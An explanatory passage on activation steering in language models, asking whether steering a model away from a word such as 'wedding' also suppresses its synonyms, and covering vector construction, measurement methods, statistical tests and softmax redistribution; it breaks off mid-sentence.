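# Does steering a language model away from a word also suppress its synonyms, paraphrases and related concepts?

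## What does it mean to suppress a word or a concept by steering?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers it computes while it runs. The prompt and the model's weights (the parameters learned in training) stay the same. Engineers can use this edit to bring a topic or tone into the output, or reverse it to keep one out.

Suppose someone steers a model to stop it from writing *wedding*. The steering may remove only that word, so that the model can still write *marriage ceremony*, or it may remove the whole subject, including brides and honeymoons. It may also work on one prompt and fail on another. How a model gets from the prompt to the next word helps explain why all of these are possible.

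### From prompt to next word

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. One word can have several token forms, because *wedding*, *Wedding* and *wedding* with a space before it are different strings. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, checked up to eight written forms of each word when measuring how likely a model was to produce it.

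The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The list has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, the model that *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) uses for its wedding experiments. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from it, partly by using the vectors of earlier tokens and partly by processing each position on its own, and adds the result back to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and position an activation.

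After the last layer the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, its logit. The logit of *wedding* is high when the final vector points in much the same direction as the *wedding* row. The softmax function then converts the logits ℓ into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

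The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. The model picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

Steering intervenes partway through. Someone picks a layer, edits the residual stream there and lets the later layers carry on with the edited vector.

### Building a steering vector

Steering rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a concept as a direction in its activation space. Moving the activations along that direction should then strengthen the concept, and moving them the opposite way should weaken it. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the steering toolkit EasySteer, treat the hypothesis as steering's theoretical foundation.

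The usual way to find the direction is a difference of means, which *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) sets out as follows. Take a set of texts D₊ that contain the concept and a set D₋ that do not. Run the model on all of them, record the activation a(p) for each text p, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (1/|D₊|) Σ a(p) over D₊ − (1/|D₋|) Σ a(p) over D₋

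For *wedding*, D₊ might contain descriptions of weddings and D₋ descriptions of other events. What the two sets share, such as English grammar, cancels out, leaving v with their average difference. Each layer and token position yields its own candidate vector. According to *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), some researchers try the candidates and keep the one with the strongest or clearest effect, while others use a numerical criterion.

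This form of steering goes back to Activation Addition, which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023. Subramani and colleagues had steered a model with vectors in 2022, but they found each one by gradient descent. Activation Addition only requires subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from its activations on another. One of the original pairs was "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly." A larger test used the word *weddings* and a blank prompt. When the researchers added the vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, over 90% of the completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it. To steer the model away from weddings, one subtracts the vector instead of adding it.

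A vector for a single word is harder to build than one for a behaviour. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) point out in *AutoLexSteer* that a refusal can be paired with an answer to the same question, but a word like *bank* has no natural counterpart. If the two sets of texts used to build a vector also differ in length, syntax or format, the vector picks up those differences too. They address this with prompts based on the game of Hangman. One prompt asks the model to guess a word from the clues *money, finance, teller, account* (bank), and the other from *money, finance, bonds, reserve* (treasury). The shared clues hold the subject constant, and the remaining clues provide the contrast.

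How far suppression can spread depends a good deal on the contrast used to build the vector. A *wedding* vector built against texts on unrelated subjects will probably represent churches, families and flowers as well as the word itself. A vector built from clues for *wedding* against clues for *marriage* should be much narrower. Subtracting it would push the model from *wedding* towards *marriage*, so *marriage* would be unsurprising in the output.

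Instead of averaging, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) train their vectors in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*. They adjust each vector so that steering in one direction makes responses with the concept more likely, and steering in the other makes them less likely. Other researchers take a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that splits an activation into many directions, some of which respond to a recognisable concept.

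### Three formulas for taking a concept out

Let h be the activation at the chosen layer, v the steering vector, and v̂ the vector v scaled to length 1. The dot product h·v̂ measures how far h extends along v̂, which is, loosely, how much *wedding* the activation contains.

The simplest edit is subtraction, **h − αv**, where α is the steering strength. It subtracts the same amount whatever h contains.

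Projection removal, **h − (h·v̂)v̂**, subtracts the activation's entire component along the direction. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) calls this directional ablation and credits it to Arditi and colleagues in 2024. Full removal has no strength to set, but one can also remove only a fraction of the component, as *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) does with the several directions that span its emotion space.

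The gated form, h − max(0, h·v̂)v̂, removes the component of h along v̂ only when it is positive. Wu and colleagues use it for suppression with their trained vectors.

An activation with two numbers can show how the edits differ. The first number stands for *wedding* and the second for everything else, so v = v̂ = (1, 0).

| Edit | Result for h = (3, 1) | Result for h = (−1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction, α = 2 | (1, 1) | (−3, 1) |
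| Subtraction, α = 5 | (−2, 1) | (−6, 1) |
| Projection removal | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Gated removal | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |

With h = (3, 1), subtracting 2 reduces the *wedding* component from 3 to 1. Subtracting 5 overshoots to −2, a value that the model may seldom produce on its own. Projection removal sets the component to 0. With h = (−1, 1), the activation already points away from weddings, and projection removal moves it back towards them, from −1 to 0. The gated form avoids this by leaving the activation unchanged.

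Newer methods use finer gates. *GAPS* (2026) decides separately whether to edit each number in the activation. It compares how well the unwanted concept and the desired one explain the number's current value, and edits the number only if the unwanted concept is the more likely explanation.

The example is simpler than a real model because none of these edits changes the second number. In a real model, the directions of other concepts are rarely exactly perpendicular to v, so an edit along v also affects those concepts and shifts the odds of other words. For example, when *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) applied projection removal at one layer of a model, the edit wiped out the classes it should have preserved along with the target class, and the model became very bad at predicting text. An intervention can therefore succeed at suppression but have low selectivity, which is the degree to which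 it leaves unrelated text unchanged.

An earlier form of projection removal was used in document search. In *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval*, Widdows (2003) used it to exclude a meaning from a search. The standard Boolean method discards every document that contains the unwanted word. Widdows instead made the query vector perpendicular to that word's vector, which reduced the occurrence of the word's synonyms and neighbours by as much as 76% compared with the Boolean method. The figure does not carry over to language models, because a search engine ranks documents rather than writing them, but it is an early sign that removing a direction can suppress words that a string match misses.

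### Instructions and token bans

Steering is an alternative to two more familiar ways of keeping a word out of a model's output. One is to instruct the model not to use the word. An instruction not to use *wedding*, for example, is text in the prompt, and its effect depends on how the model processes it. Rana tested such instructions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 2,500 prompts that each had one expected answer. The model used the forbidden word in 5% of samples when its chance of doing so without the instruction was below 20%, and in 44% when that chance was 80% or more. The instruction also has to name the word, and in 27% of the failures it made the word more likely.

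The other way is to ban the token at the output by setting its logit to −∞ before the softmax. OpenAI offers a milder version, a bias of −100 that usually blocks a token, and warns on its help page that the setting accepts tokens, not text. A ban cannot suppress synonyms because it leaves every other logit unchanged. It makes them more likely, since the softmax redistributes the banned token's probability among the remaining tokens in proportion to their own. For example, if the model gives *wedding* a probability of 0.6, *marriage* 0.2 and all other tokens together 0.2, banning *wedding* raises *marriage* to 0.5.

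Banning more tokens does not amount to banning a concept. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had models play the Italian edition of Taboo, a game in which players describe a word without using certain others. In one condition, they banned every token that began the same way as the stem of a forbidden word. For one card, which forbade a phrase containing the short words *per* and *la*, this banned 2,171 tokens, including the unrelated *larghezza* ("width"). The same kind of ban on the English stem *wed* would block *Wednesday* but still allow *marriage*.

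The same experiment compared the three approaches on one model, Google's Gemma-3-4b-it. With no restriction, 34.0% of its descriptions obeyed the rules of the game. An instruction raised the share to 91.2%, and two versions of the ban raised it to 98.5% and 96.4%. Steering with sparse autoencoder features reached only 55.7%. Steering may do better with a different method, since the team tried only one. They took a single feature for each forbidden word, averaged the features across the card and pushed the activation away from the average. The score measures only how well each approach keeps out the forbidden words and words with the same stem. A description that uses a synonym passes, so the score doesn't measure whether the concept was suppressed.

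Some methods combine features of a ban and steering. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents Steerling, a model with 8 billion parameters and a built-in module of named concepts. To suppress a concept, its developers push the internal representation away from it and lower each token's logit in proportion to the token's alignment with the concept. The second step acts on the output, as a ban does, but requires no list of words. It can lower the logits of both *wedding* and *marriage* if both align with the concept.

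### Three kinds of carry-over

The question of how far suppression reaches is really three questions, and each needs its own test.

**Other words in the output.** With the prompt fixed, an edit that targets *wedding* may also change how often the model writes *marriage*, *nuptials* or *bride*. If the model stops writing *wedding* but expresses the same concept with *nuptials*, the result is substitution. To detect this, a tester has to look for a concept set, meaning the target word with its inflections, synonyms and other expressions of the same idea. The measured rate depends on which words are in the set. Turner and colleagues counted nine wedding-related words, including *bride*, *groom* and *honeymoon* but not *nuptials*.

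**Other wordings of the input.** A vector that works on "Describe a wedding" may not work on "What happens on the day two people get married?" or on the same request in Italian. Subtraction makes the same edit each time, but the activations differ. In the two-number example, a prompt that produces (6, 1) instead of (3, 1) still has 4 units of *wedding* left after a subtraction of 2. Projection removal adjusts to the amount of *wedding* present, but it also depends on the new wording using the same direction, which a translated prompt may not do.

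Suppression can be tested on unfinished sentences that lead to a word without using it, such as "The bride threw her bouquet, and the guests agreed that it had been a beautiful", which leads to *wedding*. Wang and colleagues test their vectors this way. They had GPT-4o write openings that leave out the intended word but get the model to supply it in at least 60% of trials, and they compare these with openings that lead to a related word or an unrelated one. Continuations are likely to be a harder test than open questions, because a model that answers a question about summer parties can simply talk about something other than weddings. The sentence about the bride leaves few alternatives, so a model that has dropped *wedding*, *marriage* and *nuptials* from all its ordinary answers could still finish it with *wedding*.

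## How is the rate of occurrence measured before and after steering?

To measure suppression, a tester compares two sets of responses from the same model, one produced normally and one with steering switched on. The steps are:

1. Write down the concept set, listing every expression that will count.
2. Run the same prompts with and without steering.
3. Count the responses that contain the target word, and those that contain any member of the concept set.
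4. Compare the two runs prompt by prompt.
5. Check that the steered responses are still fluent.

The concept set has to be chosen before the tester reads the steered responses. Otherwise the tester will include the substitutes that appeared there and may overlook expressions that only the unsteered model used. It is safer to build the set from a dictionary or from responses to other prompts.

The steered and unsteered runs should have identical settings apart from the steering itself. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering methods, samples each token from the model's own probabilities and omits the repetition penalty that many steering studies add. This penalty makes a token less likely once it has appeared, so it changes how often a word recurs with or without steering.

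Because the model samples its tokens at random, some responses that contained *wedding* in one unsteered run will lack it in a second, and others will gain it. If steering suppresses the word, more responses will lose it than gain it between the unsteered and steered runs.

### Six ways to count

Each way of counting makes its own mistakes, shown here for *wedding*.

| Counter | What it can miss | What it can wrongly include |
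|---|---|---|
| Exact match | *weddings*, *nuptials* | the film title *Muriel's Wedding* |
| Inflected forms | *nuptials* | the same film title |
| Synonym list | "they said 'I do'" | "a marriage of flavours" |
| Embedding similarity | a passing mention in a long text | a text about divorce |
| LLM judge | depends on its instructions | depends on its instructions |
| Next-token probability | anything after the next token | other words that start with the same token |

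Exact matching is easy, and anyone can repeat it and get the same number. Allowing for inflections takes a little more care. When Bazzani and Mossing (2026) checked guesses at a secret word in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, a study of models that describe another model's activations in words, they ignored capitalization and the endings *-s*, *-es*, *-ing* and *-ed*. This rule matches *weddings* to *wedding* but not to *wed*, because removing *-ing* leaves *wedd*. A dictionary of word forms avoids the problem.

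A synonym list is the simplest way to detect substitution. A longer list catches more substitutes but also produces more false hits, since words such as *union* and *match* usually have nothing to do with weddings. Reporting a separate count for each word lets readers see whether one ambiguous word accounts for the result.

Embedding similarity can measure occurrence without a word list. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used a separate network to turn a concept's name and each response into vectors, then measured the cosine of the angle between them. The closer the cosine is to 1, the closer the response is to the concept. They averaged the scores for each of 48 combinations of model and method, and these averages ranked the combinations almost exactly as an LLM judge did, with a rank correlation of 0.97. But all the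 combinations were attempts to add a concept rather than suppress one, and an average hides errors on single responses. Turning the cosine into an occurrence rate also requires a cut-off. The cosine may not separate synonyms from related concepts, since a text about bridesmaids may score as close to *wedding* as one that uses *nuptials*.

An LLM judge's count depends on its instructions. Bazzani and Mossing asked theirs whether a text was noticeably about a concept, counting synonyms and close variants but ignoring a single incidental use of a common word in an unrelated sense. Under those instructions, *nuptials* counts but "a marriage of flavours" doesn't. They asked separately whether the text had broken down into repetition or nonsense.

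Next-token probability needs no generated text at all. The tester gives the model a prompt, reads the probabilities it assigns to the next token, and adds up those of the tokens in the concept set C:

P(C) = Σ p(z) over all z in C

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) tracks how this sum changes with steering strength. The sum has no sampling noise, so it immediately shows a fall from 2% to 1% that would otherwise take thousands of sampled responses to establish. The method suits unfinished sentences where the word should come next, but it is less useful for open questions, where *wedding* might appear only in the third sentence. It also assumes that a concept corresponds to a set of tokens, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that abstract concepts rarely do.

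### Length and fluency

Two common measures of occurrence are the rate per response, which is the share of responses that contain the word at least once, and the rate per word, which is the number of occurrences divided by the total number of words. One response that repeats *wedding* thirty times barely affects the rate per response but can account for most of the rate per word.

The rate per response also depends on length. Suppose each word a model writes has a 0.5% chance of being *wedding*, independently of the others. The chance that a response of n words contains it at least once is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 63% for 200 words and 22% for 50. If steering only shortened responses from 200 words to 50, the rate per response would fall by almost two thirds, while the rate per word would stay at 0.5%. The rate of synonyms per response and an LLM judge's count would fall too, since a shorter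 response has less room for any mention of weddings.

Dividing the number of mentions by the length of the text does not correct for incoherent output. If a model steered away from weddings writes "the of the of the" for 200 words, any method of counting mentions will give a result of zero, which looks like successful suppression. The tester therefore has to check fluency separately.

Researchers often measure the fluency of steered text by its perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text. In the experiments of Macocco and colleagues, the rank correlation between perplexity and judged fluency was 0. One model steered towards carrots kept repeating "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot," which has low perplexity because the repetition is predictable. Vivid, unusual prose can also be fluent despite having high perplexity.

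The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, did much better, with a correlation of 0.81. The carrot sentence has 10 words, 6 of them different, so its ratio is 0.6. Writing it twice halves the ratio to 0.3. Ordinary text also repeats more words as it gets longer, so comparing ratios is only fair between passages of similar length.

### A worked example of substitution

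In a hypothetical test, 200 prompts are run with and without steering against *wedding*. Inflections of *wedding* count as the target word. The synonym list contains *nuptials*, *marriage ceremony* and similar expressions.

| Invented counts, out of 200 | Without steering | With steering | Responses that lose it | Responses that gain it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target word | 96 | 12 | 86 | 2 | −87.5% |
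| Synonyms | 40 | 58 | 8 | 26 | +45% |
| Whole concept set | 120 | 66 | 62 | 8 | −45% |

The first two rows add up to more than the third because some responses contain both the target word and a synonym.

Since every prompt has a response in each run, the right comparison is a paired one. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, ignores the responses that stay the same and uses only those that change. If steering had no effect, losses and gains should be about equally common. With b losses and c gains, the test statistic is:

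χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If there were no real effect, a value above 3.84 would occur about one time in 20, and a value above 10.83 about one time in 1,000.

- Target word: (86 − 2)² / 88 = 80.2
- Synonyms: (8 − 26)² / 34 = 9.5
- Whole concept set: (62 − 8)² / 70 = 41.7

All three changes are too large to attribute to chance. For the synonyms, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.002 if steering had no effect. Pairing the two runs matters, because a standard test that treated them as unrelated samples would give a test statistic of only 4.4 for the synonyms.

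Steering cut use of the word by 87.5%, but a third of the model's responses still mention a wedding, compared with 60% before. Responses that express the concept only through a synonym more than doubled, from 24 (120 − 96) to 54 (66 − 12). If the tester published only the first row, readers would see a large drop with very strong statistical support and would probably conclude that the model had almost stopped writing about weddings.

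The table also compares responses to the same prompt before and after steering. Steering removed the target word from 86 responses but removed the concept altogether from only 62, so at least 24 of the 86 still express the concept in other words.

McNemar's test shows that losses outnumber gains across the whole concept set, but a significant result doesn't mean that the concept has gone. The size of the effect has to be reported separately. Here the rate falls by 27 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 34. The real effect could be smaller if some of the responses are broken text. If 30 of the 62 responses that lost the concept were gibberish, only 32 readable responses would have lost it.

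McNemar's test assumes that the 200 pairs are independent. If they came from ten responses to each of 20 prompts, the test would overstate the evidence, because responses to the same prompt resemble one another. A tester can instead resample whole prompts at random many times and see how much the result varies. This method also works for the rate per word, which McNemar's test can't handle because it requires a yes or no for each response.

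### Controls

Any large enough push can disturb a model, so a drop in how often *wedding* appears might have little to do with the steering vector's direction. One way to check is to subtract a random vector of equal length. If this removes *wedding* as often as subtracting the real vector does, the direction doesn't explain the drop. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a similar control in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* They shuffle the texts used to build the vector into two arbitrary groups and subtract one group's average from the other's. This keeps the texts and the procedure but removes the original contrast between the texts. The two averages are similar, so the resulting vector is usually short and has to be scaled up to the real vector's length for a fair test.

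Projection removal needs a different adjustment. In a model with 1,600 numbers per activation, such as GPT-2-XL, the component along a random direction is typically about 1/√1600, or one fortieth, of the activation's length. Removing it changes almost nothing, so removing the real direction would seem effective by comparison even if it did only general damage. A better control moves the activation along the random direction by the same distance as removal moves it along the real one.

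Bazzani and Mossing used another check when they built steering vectors for a list of concepts. They dropped xylophones because adding that vector didn't make the model talk about xylophones. The check also applies to suppression. If adding a vector can't bring a concept into the text, failing to remove the concept by subtracting the vector is weak evidence about how far suppression spreads.

Unrelated prompts measure selectivity. A tester suppressing *wedding* could include prompts about camping trips and tax returns, and check whether the answers get worse or whether words such as *family* become rarer. Yang and colleagues do this on a larger scale, testing general knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. For each test, they report the change from the unsteered model's score on the same prompts. Without that comparison, a model's existing weakness in mathematics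 could be mistaken for harm caused by steering.

An instruction-only baseline shows whether steering achieves more than telling the model to avoid the concept. Wu and colleagues compared their trained vectors with instructions that GPT-4o-mini wrote for each concept. On a suppression score from 0 to 2, the instructions scored between 1.26 and 1.45 on Gemma models of four sizes, and the vectors scored between 0.83 and 1.21. By contrast, Macocco and colleagues found that all three of their steering methods reduced toxic language more than prompting did. The two studies used different models, instructions and prompts, and suppressed different things, so each new experiment needs its own baseline.

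The tester should choose the steering strength on one set of prompts and measure its effect on another. Trying many strengths and reporting the best result can overstate the effect, because a strength may score well by chance. AxBench tries 14 strengths on ten prompts per concept, uses five prompts to pick the best and scores it on the other five. Yang and colleagues pick one strength per method for their tests of generalisation, using all their English evaluation prompts, and acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic. For their main comparison they plot the intended effect against the side effects over a range of strengths, so they don't need to pick one. The criterion for choosing a strength also matters in a suppression test. The strength that minimises *wedding* may produce many synonyms or ruin the text, so it is safer to choose the one that minimises the rate for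 the whole concept set while meeting a minimum standard of fluency.

### What AxBench scores

Many steering studies use AxBench's scoring or a variant of it. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, gives each response a mark of 0, 1 or 2 for each of three things: how well it incorporates the concept (c), how closely it relates to the instruction (i), and how fluent it is (f). The overall score is their harmonic mean:

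S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

If any mark is 0, S is 0, so a method can't make up for gibberish by expressing the concept strongly. A response with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. One with marks of 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. The judge gives the three marks in separate calls because, when it gave a single rating, it usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction.

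The benchmark measures how well a method adds a concept. To measure suppression, Wu and colleagues replace the concept score c with 2 − c, so a response without the concept gets 2. They also rewrite the prompts to call for the concept, because with ordinary prompts an unsteered model asked about tax returns would get full marks for not mentioning apple trees.

The reversed score can't detect substitution, because the judge scores whether the concept is present and doesn't record which words express it. If *nuptials* replaces *wedding*, c will probably stay at 2, which correctly shows that the concept is still there but hides the loss of the target word. The reversed score also gives half credit for suppression to a clumsy mention of a wedding, because AxBench assigns the middle score of 1 to a concept that is present "but minimally or awkwardly incorporated."

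Successful suppression may lower the score for following the instruction. If the prompt calls for a wedding, a response that avoids the subject is likely to look less relevant. Wu and colleagues' main comparison also has no row for the unsteered model, so it is hard to tell how much of a score is due to the intervention. Five test prompts per concept are enough for an average over hundreds of concepts, but far too few to estimate the rate for a single word.

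A low score can also reflect a poorly chosen direction. In AxBench, sparse autoencoder features did much worse than prompting and fine-tuning. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used supervised data to select and label the features, and its results came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning.

### How reliable are LLM judges?

Recent checks suggest that LLM judges are good at recognising whether a concept is present but less good at judging fluency. Macocco and colleagues marked nearly 1,200 responses from models steered or prompted towards a concept, without knowing which method had produced each one, and compared their marks with those of their LLM judge, OLMo2-32B. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For the presence of the concept, kappa was 0.78, not far below the 0.82 between human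 raters on a small shared set covering all the measures. In 55 cases, though, the judge and the human gave opposite marks (0 and 2). For the removal of toxic language, kappa was 0.86 on 200 responses, with no opposite marks. For fluency, it was 0.62.

*Steering Without Breaking* (2026) found a similar gap with a different judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 100 texts, the judge agreed with the human consensus 97% of the time about topic and 73% of the time about fluency. The lower agreement on fluency is a problem for suppression tests, which rely on the fluency rating to distinguish a model that avoids weddings from one that has stopped making sense.

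Percentages like these can mislead when nearly all the texts have the same label. In the same study, two people agreed on the sentiment of 98% of the texts but had a kappa near 0, because they gave almost every text the same label. Successful suppression creates the same imbalance. In the invented example, only 12 of the 200 steered responses contain the target word, so a judge that always answered "absent" would be right 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0. Checking a sample in which every label is well represented avoids this problem. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) did this with three labels: normal, related to the concept, and corrupted. The judge matched a human annotator on 94% of the texts and found 92% of the 26 that were related to the concept.

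*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) also gives broken text its own label, alongside labels for steering that was too weak and steering that worked. On 600 responses, GPT-5-nano's labels had a kappa of 0.83 with those of human annotators. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), an LLM judge instead saw both the steered and unsteered responses to a prompt and decided whether the steered one showed a reasoning strategy more clearly. It agreed with human annotators 82% of the time. Reasoning strategies are vaguer than words, so agreement may be different for a concept like weddings.

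*MetaSteer* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.70 between GPT-4o-mini and a human, but this is based on only 50 responses and one annotator. It also raises the concern that in steering research the same model often both generates and evaluates texts. In AxBench, for example, GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that express each concept and then judged the steered responses. The model may recognise its own ways of expressing a concept more readily than others.

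Apart from the toxicity test, these checks mostly concern concepts that steering was meant to add. A judge that recognises an obvious mention of a wedding may still miss a euphemism, which a suppressed model might produce. Such errors matter most when they are more common in one run than in the other. Suppose that 60% of responses mention a wedding in both runs, but the judge detects 90% of the mentions in normal text and only 60% in the more awkward steered text. The measured rate would fall from 54% to 36% even though the true rate had not changed.

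The judge's refusals can bias the count too. In Bazzani and Mossing's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined to judge about 4% of the texts, and they passed those to another model. Dropping such texts would be riskier in a suppression test, because a judge is more likely to refuse texts about violence or drugs, which are among the concepts people most want to suppress. If the judge refuses more often when the concept is present, dropping the refused texts lowers the measured rate. A tester can catch both problems by marking a sample from each run by hand, including refused texts, without knowing which responses came from the steered model.

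## Why would steering against one word change the odds of other words?

Steering against *happy* usually lowers the logit of *glad* too, because similar words tend to have similar rows in the unembedding matrix. But the probability that *happy* loses goes to other words, and *glad* is one of the most likely to replace it. Whether *glad* becomes more or less common depends on which effect is stronger.

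### The effect on logits

The calculation is easiest for an edit at the last layer, leaving out the final rescaling. If u_w is the row for word w in the unembedding, subtracting αv from the activation h changes the word's logit to:

ℓ′(w) = u_w·(h − αv) = ℓ(w) − α(u_w·v)

Each word's logit falls by α(u_w·v). The drop is large for a word whose row points in nearly the same direction as v, and zero for a word whose row is perpendicular to it. A word whose row points the opposite way gets a higher logit. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the effect of steering by comparing a prompt's logits with and without the edit.

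For projection removal, the same calculation gives a drop of (h·v̂)(u_w·v̂) for a word *w*. With either edit, the drop for *glad* divided by the drop for *happy* is (u_glad·v)/(u_happy·v), regardless of the prompt or the strength of the edit. If this ratio is 0.3, *glad* drops 30% as much as *happy*.

Researchers can see which words a vector favours by multiplying it by the unembedding and listing the tokens with the highest scores, a method called the logit lens. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) applied it to a steering vector for safe behaviour, and many of the top ten tokens were words for caution, in English and other languages. Subtracting such a vector would directly lower the logits of all these words. Vectors for the study's other tasks showed no such pattern, so the logit lens doesn't always reveal which words a vector will affect.

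### Where the lost probability goes

Suppose the next token is *happy* with probability 0.50, *glad* with 0.20, *sad* with 0.10 and something else with 0.20, and that steering lowers the logit of *happy* by 3. In the softmax, this multiplies the weight of *happy* by e⁻³, or about 0.05, taking it from 0.50 to 0.025. If no other logit changes, the weights now add up to 0.525. The softmax divides each weight by this total so that they add up to 1, which raises *glad* from 0.20 to 0.20/0.525, or about 0.38.

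| Share of the drop that *glad* takes | *happy* | *glad* | *sad* | Others | *happy* or *glad* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| None | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 30% | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| 80% | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.13 |

At 30%, the two effects cancel and the probability of *glad* doesn't change. At 80%, it falls almost as much as that of *happy*. The probability of *happy* ends up between 0.05 and 0.07 in all three cases, so it is almost useless for judging whether the model can still express the concept. A token ban is the extreme case, in which the drop is infinite and no other word shares it.

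In general, if steering lowers the logit of each word w by d(w), the new probabilities are:

p′(w) = p(w)e^(−d(w)) / Σ p(z)e^(−d(z))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A synonym becomes less likely exactly when:

e^(−d(w)) < Σ p(z)e^(−d(z))

The right-hand side is the average factor by which steering multiplies the words' weights, counting each word in proportion to its original probability. A synonym's probability falls only if steering multiplies its weight by less than this average. For a very small edit, this means the synonym's logit has to drop by more than the average drop.

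The average depends on how likely the target word was to begin with. Suppose *happy* starts at 0.90, with *glad* at 0.05 and everything else at 0.05. The same edit frees so much probability that *glad*'s logit has to fall 77% as much as *happy*'s for *glad* to stay at 0.05. If *happy* starts at only 0.05 and *glad* at 0.20, a fall of 2% as much is enough to keep *glad* level. The same vector can therefore make *glad* more likely in a sentence where *happy* was very likely, and make both words less likely in a sentence where it wasn't.

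The outcome also depends on how strong the edit is. *Happy* can't lose more than the probability it started with, which limits how much *glad* can gain, but *glad*'s own logit can keep falling as the edit gets stronger. Suppose that in the original example, the logit of *glad* falls 20% as far as the logit of *happy*. When the logit of *happy* has fallen by 2, the probability of *glad* has risen from 0.20 to 0.27. It is back at 0.20 when the fall is just under 5, and down to 0.08 when the fall is 10. Someone who tested only a weak edit would therefore report substitution, while someone who tested only a strong one would report that suppression spreads to synonyms.

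### How the odds change with steering strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved several results about steering strength in a simplified language model. The model stores one vector for each context and multiplies it by an unembedding, with no layers in between. Each concept is a separate set of tokens, each context belongs to one concept, and the model has learned its training data perfectly. The steering vector is a difference of means. Under these assumptions, adding v with a strength of 1 raises the logit of token z by:

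M(z) = average of log p(z | c) over contexts with the concept − average of log p(z | c) over contexts without it

Subtracting αv lowers token z's logit by αM(z), so αM(z) replaces d(w) in the formula above. M is positive for every token in the concept and zero or negative for all others, so subtracting the vector always lowers the total probability of the concept's tokens. This total falls along an S-shaped curve as α increases, steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

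Subtracting the vector can still make a single synonym more likely. Each token's probability peaks at one steering strength and falls on either side of it, except for the tokens with the highest and lowest M. Under some further assumptions, Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that words in the concept peak when the vector is added, so subtracting it lowers all their probabilities. But this proof covers only contexts from outside the concept. In a context that already calls for happiness, the most likely tokens have high M, and a word only loosely tied to happiness can have an M below their average. The formula then implies that a weak subtraction raises the word's probability and a stronger one lowers it, as in the example where *glad* shares 20% of the drop.

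The theory predicts that as the subtraction grows without limit, all the probability moves to the tokens with the lowest M, and every concept without one of those tokens vanishes, even if it is unrelated to the target. A fall in *glad* under very strong steering is poor evidence that the model treats it as related to *happy*, because unrelated words such as *tent* and *invoice* may have fallen just as far.

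The theory also predicts that, for small steering strengths, the model's prediction error on its training data rises with the square of the strength, so doubling a small strength quadruples the increase in error. The increase is larger when M varies widely among the tokens that the model was likely to write. A vector that moved all their logits by the same amount would not increase the error, but it would not change the output either.

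### Words that rise because they point the other way

In the last row of the table, redistribution raises the probability of *sad* from 0.10 to 0.29, even though its logit hasn't changed. If the unembedding row for *sad* points away from v, subtracting v raises its logit as well. A rise of 1.5 would bring its probability to 0.65.

The choice of texts without the concept has a strong influence on which words gain in this way. In the model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, let a be the probability of a token in contexts from its own concept, b its probability elsewhere, and f the fraction of the contrast texts that belong to its concept. For a token outside the target concept:

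M(z) = −f log(a/b)

Suppose *sad* has a probability of 0.20 in sad contexts and 0.01 in others, so that log(a/b) is about 3. If all the contrast texts are sad, subtracting the vector with a strength of 1 raises the logit of *sad* by 3. The rise is 0.3 if only a tenth of them are sad, and zero if none are. A vector built only from happy and sad texts is therefore a poor choice for making a model less cheerful without making it gloomy.

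In a real model, the words that become more likely can be unrelated to the target rather than opposite to it. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives an example from Steerling, the model with a built-in module of named concepts. Its developers subtracted the contribution of a concept for academic and commercial publishing directly from the logits. Publishing words became less likely, but words such as *problem* and *breakpoints* became more likely because their unembedding rows happened to point away from the concept.

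Their solution is to ignore negative alignments. Let e be the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, and s the suppression strength. Plain subtraction changes the logit of word w to ℓ(w) − s(u_w·e). The corrected version is:

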